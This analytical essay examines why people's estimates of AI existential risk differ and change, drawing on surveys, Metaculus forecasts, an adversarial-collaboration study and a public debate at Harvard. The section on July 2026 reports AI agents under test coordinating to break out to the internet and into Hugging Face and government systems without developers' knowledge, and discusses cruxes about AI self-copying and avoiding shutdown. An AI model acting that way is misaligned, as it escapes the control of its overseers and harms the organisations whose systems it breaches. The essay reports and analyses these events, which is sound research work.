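The panel covers many professions, so we can learn little from it about the people who worry most. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed attendees before the event. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the average 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They also asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopt it. The median answer was 2033, with answers ranging from 2027 to 2045.

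Attendees thus expected AGI a couple of decades before the expert panel did, and their median risk estimate was five times the panel's 5% for 2100. That fits the timelines explanation, but the comparison is loose because the Summit question counts disempowerment and doesn't mention AI. One attendee was thinking mostly of nuclear war. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome.

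Comparing the attendees with one another at least keeps the questions the same. Those who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between expected year and risk estimate was −0.25, where −1 would be an exact straight-line relationship and zero would be no such tendency. Squaring −0.25 gives about 0.06, so differences in expected year account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The rest comes from other disagreements, including how dangerous AGI would be and what counts as disempowerment. With only 59 people, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so the true link could be moderate or practically absent.

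AGI dates explain little of the disagreement about risk partly because the attendees mostly agree about the dates, so a difference of one year could still matter. Half of the attendees chose years between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about four years. The standard deviation of their risk estimates was 24 percentage points. On those figures, the best-fitting line adds about 1.5 points of risk for each year that AGI comes sooner, slightly more than the one point a year that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumed.

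Hardly any of this link can come from AGI being more likely to arrive before 2100. Every attendee gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2045. With another 55 years to go after that, nearly all of them must have thought it very likely to arrive by 2100, and moving the arrival date from 2040 to 2030 would barely raise that probability. The link may instead come from the other two routes, less time to prepare and more dangerous methods, or from something like temperament that influenced both answers.

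The attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. This is weak evidence that people with short timelines see misalignment as a bigger danger, since they may only see it as more urgent.

Attendees also disagreed about deep learning. In essays for the event, some argued that researchers had largely fixed the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. This disagreement could account for much of the remaining 94%, but the published results don't connect these views to attendees' risk estimates.

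### Who was invited

The strongest complaint about the survey was that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike. One critic guessed that this group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also objected that attendees had been given essays by some of the group's most prominent members, and that the published results were then presented as what leaders in the field agree on. An organiser accepted that the guest list favoured certain views but thought many people had answered the survey before reading the essays.

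Another critic listed groups he thought such an event might miss, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. A third commenter pointed out that the selection affects estimates of when AGI will arrive as well as estimates of risk, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to pursue a career in AI safety.

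Leaving out people with distant dates affects the correlation as well as the 25%, because it narrows the range of years, which usually makes a correlation weaker. The few people with later dates who do join the field may also be unusual. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and still works on AI safety probably thinks it would be very dangerous whenever it came. Their high estimates would hide part of the link between early dates and worry. On the other hand, attendees know each other and read the same essays, so they may pick up short timelines and high risk estimates together, which would create a link that didn't come from reasoning about AGI. The survey can't show which of these effects was larger.

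### When the forecast date moved later

If changing timelines explain changes in risk estimates, those estimates should fall when timelines lengthen. Metaculus seems to offer a period for testing this, because its median date for the first weakly general AI system moved 16 months later in 11 months. The median answer to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027 on 31 August 2025 and 17 October 2027 by the end of October. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed 23 August 2028.

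Much of this change would have happened even if the forecasters had learned only that the system hadn't arrived yet. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. By late July 2026, roughly a third of their original probability was on dates that had already passed. If they had ruled out those dates and kept the relative probabilities of the rest, their median would have moved to about the middle of 2029 (assuming an even spread between the published dates). The actual median was almost a year earlier, so progress during the year had probably impressed them, even though their median moved later.

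The date also depends on the rules for resolving the question, a frequent complaint about such websites. The estimate for a stricter Metaculus question, on the first "general AI system", has barely changed in 2026. It was September 2032 in a March copy preserved by Longterm Wiki and October 2032 in the July list. The AI Futures Project moved its own forecasts to earlier dates that spring, so there was no general lengthening of timelines to test.

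There also appear to be no repeated risk estimates from the same forecasters for this period. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, people who predicted an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic effects. This impression of public debate doesn't show that anyone's P(doom) fell, or that later expected dates for AGI caused any such fall.

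### The break-in of July 2026

The opposite case would be strong evidence about safety that has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without the researchers' knowledge. Hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. By October, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), agents from four companies had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia.

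The break-in also showed that the agents were capable, but it bore mainly on whether developers could control them. If risk estimates depended only on timelines, they should hardly have changed. If they also depended on evidence about how trained systems behave, people who had not expected something like this should have raised their conditional risk. But some people might have raised it because the gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures made them lose confidence in the company, not because they had changed their view of what training does to a network.

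To measure the change, researchers would need answers to the same risk question from the same people before and after July, and no such pair seems to exist. The Summit survey took place in February, and the expert panel's survey wave on risk closed on 10 June. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced another study on 3 June, in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe on the present course. The study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. That threshold is so much lower than the panel's that the study's estimates can't be used as a baseline for any other group's later estimates.

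The closest thing to a regular measurement began too late, in September, when the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Four leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks for it every week. On 10 September, their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times what the panel's experts gave in the spring, but the difference is not evidence that the break-in raised anyone's estimate, because it compares AI models with people. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

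In October, Harford reported that the AI forecasters' estimate for 2050 was less than 5%. If he was citing the same measure, it had fallen by at least a percentage point in a few weeks. Week-to-week changes of that size would make it hard to see the effect of a single incident.

The models also estimated how their forecasts would change if AI capabilities advanced faster than they expected over the following six months. For a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own predictions, their estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The human panel also associated faster progress with more near-term risk. The models' answers are weaker evidence than the panel's because AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten.

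Several individuals gave high estimates after the break-in. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had defended the counting argument, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Without an earlier estimate from him for the same event, we can't tell whether he changed his mind because of the summer's events. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news article, reports that Paul Christiano gave perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would prevent his listeners from living normally within a year. That is higher than his 15% for a catastrophic loss of control within three years, but the two are compatible because the 20% also covers people whose lives suffer from collateral damage.

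There is more evidence of concern than of changed probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, and OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic warned that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", though companies have legal reasons to list even unlikely dangers in such documents. A person might support a slowdown at a P(doom) of 2% or of 50%, so none of this can substitute for a probability estimate.

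The timing also makes it hard to separate the causes of any change in estimates. In early September, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president hinted that the era of AGI might be starting. Anyone who became more worried that autumn had new reasons both to expect AGI soon and to doubt that developers could control it. August was the best month to ask people again, because it fell between the disclosure and the release, but the automated forecasts did not start until later.

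The expert panel could still find part of the answer by asking its members again about slow and rapid progress. If they had become more confident of rapid progress but no more worried about its consequences, their overall 5% for 2100 would rise while the 2% and 10% stayed about the same. If the break-in had persuaded them that AI itself was more dangerous than they had thought, the 10% should rise too.

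## Structured debates and persuasion studies

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to change forecasters' minds, whereas its later expert panel only records their views. From June to October 2022, the institute had AI experts and superforecasters work together on long-range forecasts of threats to humanity and gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments. If risk estimates depend mainly on arguments, several months of exchanging them should have brought the two groups' estimates closer together.

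*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, says that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe of any kind, including ones that humanity would survive, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear and biological threats, but the difference was largest for AI.

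The groups' short-term forecasts were often much closer. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. A five-year difference in forecasts for one capability seems far too small to explain an eightfold difference in the estimated risk of extinction by 2100.

Critics doubted that the tournament had tested the arguments fairly. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction before the tournament, and that they could not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people disagreed. Another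 said that team discussion declined as the tournament went on.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with 22 people and one main question. It chose 11 sceptics who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Psychologists call such a project an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer.

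The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would not count, so the estimates cover fewer outcomes than P(doom) does.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

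By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their average had fallen from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the direction of their change depends on the measure. The concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%. The researchers later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

In a survey after the project, each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lack of movement. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed one exception. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The two groups tended to calculate the risk in different ways, neither of which has much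 to do with how neural networks learn. The sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that would lead to extinction, which gives a low estimate of the risk, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the steps that would lead to survival, which gives a high one.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups also differed over what counts as good evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader replied that the concerned group may have had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide. Another disagreed with this defence because long arguments about the future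 are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. The second reader's objection is reasonable, although the forecasters earned those records mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public reacted to AI in the weeks after GPT-4 came out, and one of them dropped from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition of existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

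The most worried people in the study became less worried in the two months after such an impressive model appeared, although both the technical and the timelines explanations predict that estimates would rise. The reason they gave most often was politics, and Kokotajlo gave similar reasons for lowering his own estimate that spring. The study had no comparison group that made forecasts without debating, so it can't show how much the debate contributed to the change.

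### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers thought of about 250. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising and about an hour on each of four.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then calculated the risk if it didn't, using the averaging rule behind predictable updating. In one example, Alice puts the overall risk at 20%, gives a crux a 35% chance of happening, and would put the risk at 28% if it did. She must therefore put the risk at 15.7% if the crux doesn't happen, since 35% of 28% plus 65% of 15.7% is 20%.

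The researchers gave each crux two scores. The first measures how much the answer should change one person's estimate on average, and the second measures how much it should narrow the gap between two people. They calculated the second score for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

The crux that narrowed the gap most was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The pair with the median score for this crux was a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

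| | Blake | Yael | Gap in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | — |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the finding comes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combine the pair's two probabilities of a finding into one of about 22%, and calculate that settling the crux would narrow the gap by an expected 1.22 points, to 21.48. An ordinary weighted average of the figures in the table gives a gap of 21.7 points, about one point smaller than the present one. The results seem to differ because the researchers calculate a 5.35% reduction in disagreement on a logarithmic scale, then apply that percentage to the original gap. By either method, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

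The finding could still be important. Yael's estimate would rise by 7.6 points or fall by 3.5, and by Yael's own probabilities these changes average to zero, as the averaging rule requires. Yael should therefore expect the gap to stay about the same. It narrows in the calculation only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, which gives more weight to the outcome that would lower Yael's estimate. If two people agreed on the probability of a crux, they would always expect the gap to stay the same on average, unless one of them might overtake the other. A crux can therefore score badly at ending a disagreement and still cause large changes of mind, which matter more for explaining why estimates rise.

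The effect varies widely around the median pair. Resolving the same crux would remove 23% of the disagreement between another sceptic and concerned participant, while a few pairs would end up further apart.

### Evidence about safety and evidence about progress

The conditional estimates also give a rough idea of whether people's views depend more on the difficulty of alignment or on the speed of progress. Each figure below is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

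| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accept | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 10% | 26% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| AI in a major field becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 32% | 23% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
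| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 23% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The concerned participants expected a theoretical solution to alignment to remove more than 90% of the risk, even though it would reveal little about when AGI will arrive. Their high estimates evidently depend on alignment being unsolved. This fits the explanation based on arguments about deep learning fairly well, although people worried about alignment long before deep learning, and the question wasn't limited to solutions for neural networks.

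A collapse in investment would mainly slow progress. It would reduce the concerned group's median to 10%, a large drop but a smaller one than the alignment solution would produce, and would halve the sceptics' median. Sudden gains in efficiency would raise both medians, but participants tended to take such gains as a sign that AI had begun to improve itself, so their answers don't isolate the effect of AGI arriving earlier.

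The sceptics gave no weight to a solution to alignment. The median sceptic wanted to see AI behaving dangerously in the real world, and a finding that AI had the three abilities would have raised that person's estimate tenfold. The break-in of July 2026 was at least partly such a demonstration, so asking the same 11 people again would be useful.

Estimates of this kind are poor predictions of how people will change their minds. The concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their risk estimates, but three of them lowered those estimates that spring because of political attention to AI. Some answers also changed a lot with more thought. Participants considered how high they would put the risk if AI killed a growing number of people in two separate incidents. The concerned group's median answer was 37% after ten minutes on the question and 17% after about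 an hour, when one participant answered 90% and another 6%.

One crux with a later date bears more directly on timelines. The researchers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, a rate that participants thought would probably require very powerful AI. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than any concerned participant did. It was the most informative question for the concerned group.

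Yet participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. If it happened, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100, eight would lower it, and four would not change it. Those who would lower it reasoned that if humans were profiting from very powerful AI on that scale, they must have learned to control it. Someone may therefore raise their P(doom) when they come to expect transformative AI sooner, but could reasonably lower it if the AI arrives and does no great harm.

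Of the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable, but the evidence could be about either alignment or timelines.

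### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed far more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. This could mean that the groups disagree mainly about timing.

The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar probabilities that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, at least when it was defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the final medians imply that the risk of catastrophe, given that powerful AI arrives, is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Giving everyone the same probability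 of arrival would barely change this gap.

The researchers also asked about a later milestone, when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that AI could not do, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

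Answers to the displacement question depend on more than timelines, so they support a timelines account of the disagreement less strongly than they first appear to. An AI with that much power over humans would already have come close to taking over, so anyone who expects AI to remain a tool or stay under human control has to give a late date or none. The 405-year gap therefore includes much of the disagreement about danger that the dates are supposed to explain.

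The thousand-year estimates cover a wider set of outcomes than the study's main question. They include extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up exactly to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

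For the wider set of outcomes, the sceptics' estimate was about four times higher over the longer period, at 30% compared with 7.6% by 2100. Their 0.12% estimate covers only extinction or near-extinction, so the rest of the 250-fold difference between 0.12% and 30% comes from the broader definition.

Even so, the concerned group's estimate is 4.6 times the sceptics' for the period before 2100 and only 1.3 times theirs for the whole thousand years. If the groups disagreed only about how dangerous AI is, the ratio should be about the same for both periods. So timing explains part of the disagreement over this wider set of harms. But both groups expect powerful AI this century, so they disagree about how long it would take to do serious harm after it arrives, which the usual question about AGI timelines doesn't measure.

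The sceptics' figures average about a tenth of a percentage point a year this century, slightly more in the next, and only about a fortieth of a point a year after that. Most of the 20% for the last period comes from its length. The sceptics therefore also don't expect the same catastrophe as the concerned group, just a few centuries later.

The two groups may also have had different harms in mind. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, double the concerned group's 2%. The median chance of AI deliberately causing human extinction was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% in the concerned group. Similar totals over a thousand years could easily hide a lasting disagreement about extinction. Some of that disagreement is about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The sceptics' median for AI killing more than 60% of humanity before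 2100 was 1%, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, but the concerned group's was still 32%.

Disagreement between people can also have a different cause from change over time. Suppose two forecasters put the risk conditional on AGI arriving by 2100 at 40% and 1%, and both raise their probability of AGI by that date from 30% to 90%. The first forecaster's overall risk goes from 12% to 36%, and the second's from 0.3% to 0.9%. Both increases come entirely from the change in timelines, even though the forecasters disagree only about conditional risk. The adversarial collaboration is good evidence that well-informed people differ mainly for reasons other than when they expect AGI, but those people could still have become more worried because they came to expect AGI sooner.

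### Familiarity with the arguments

People who know the arguments for AI risk better tend to worry more, but it is hard to tell whether the arguments cause the worry. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. Most of the people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field reached most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship programme.

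Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to the old general argument that resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. Respondents more familiar with it tended to agree less that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, was associated with a larger difference. Among those who knew the concept, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others.

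Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. That may be true, but people who are unpersuaded early on tend to stop reading, which would produce the same correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity. The few safety researchers in the sample could also produce some of the correlation, since they know the vocabulary from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried.

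The same survey counts slightly against the idea that knowledge of machine learning itself makes people worry. The most concerned respondents were a little less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. But the concepts Field asked about, such as logistic regression (a basic statistical method), have little bearing on what goals a neural network would learn.

Concern also varied with beliefs about when and how AGI will arrive. On a five-point scale of agreement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, safety researchers averaged 1.9 and academics 3.2. Safety researchers were also more likely to think that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. Either explanation would predict this pattern. Field's question about AGI timelines does not help distinguish them, because it was about when people thought we should build AGI, not when they expected it to arrive.

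Field also ran a small randomised test of different arguments. Each participant read one of four passages and rated the same nine statements before and after reading. One passage, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was about the alignment problem. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The third was a warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mainly about technologies other than AI, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

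Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. In two of the comments Field published, readers objected to extending a graph of past progress into the future, which is an argument about timelines.

Comparing Russell's passage with Aschenbrenner's is close to comparing an argument about danger with one about arrival dates. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the test could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. A few minutes' reading may also be a poor test of these arguments, since most people who accept them have come across them many times over several years. The nine statements included no probability of catastrophe, so the test couldn't have measured how far any argument moved P(doom).

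### An evening at Harvard

A longer presentation to a more receptive audience had a clearer effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' views before and after the event.

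About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match answers across both surveys for 89 of them. The question was close to the general extinction question from AI Impacts, but it told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoints to calculate averages. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

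| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The largest individual changes were among newcomers, but the moderately familiar group contributed more than half of the total increase because it had twice as many people. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs, too few to show that the discussion reassured experts in general. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more receptive to Kestin's objection that language models learn from human data and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

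A simpler interpretation is that the experts already knew the arguments, while newcomers might change their views a lot on hearing even a weak argument for the first time. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether the arguments are sound. It suggests that talks like this one are more likely to explain why the public has become more worried than why long-standing AI safety researchers have.

The event had no control group. Everyone saw the same question twice in one evening, before and after a persuasive talk, and some may have felt that they were supposed to raise their estimates. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Kestin and Soares could have randomly assigned attendees to give their only estimate either before or after the talk, which would at least have prevented people from adjusting an answer they had just given. The speaker also co-wrote the paper and leads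 an institute that campaigns on the issue.

The comparison by familiarity is also weak because attendees rated their earlier knowledge only after the event. Someone whose estimate had just jumped might well have decided that they had known less than they thought. The audience was unusual too, since it had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and already put the risk at around 50%. Nobody asked the attendees again weeks later, when some of the effect would probably have worn off.

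Kestin and Soares did not ask when people expected AGI. Their question has no deadline and assumes that companies carry on, so someone who took it literally would have little reason to give a higher answer just because AGI seemed closer. The rise more likely reflects a change in how dangerous people thought advanced AI would be, or in whether they thought companies could build it at all. Even if people did come to see advanced AI as more dangerous, the talk and the book mix general arguments with claims about present training methods, so we can't tell from the result whether the general arguments or the claims about training methods convinced them.
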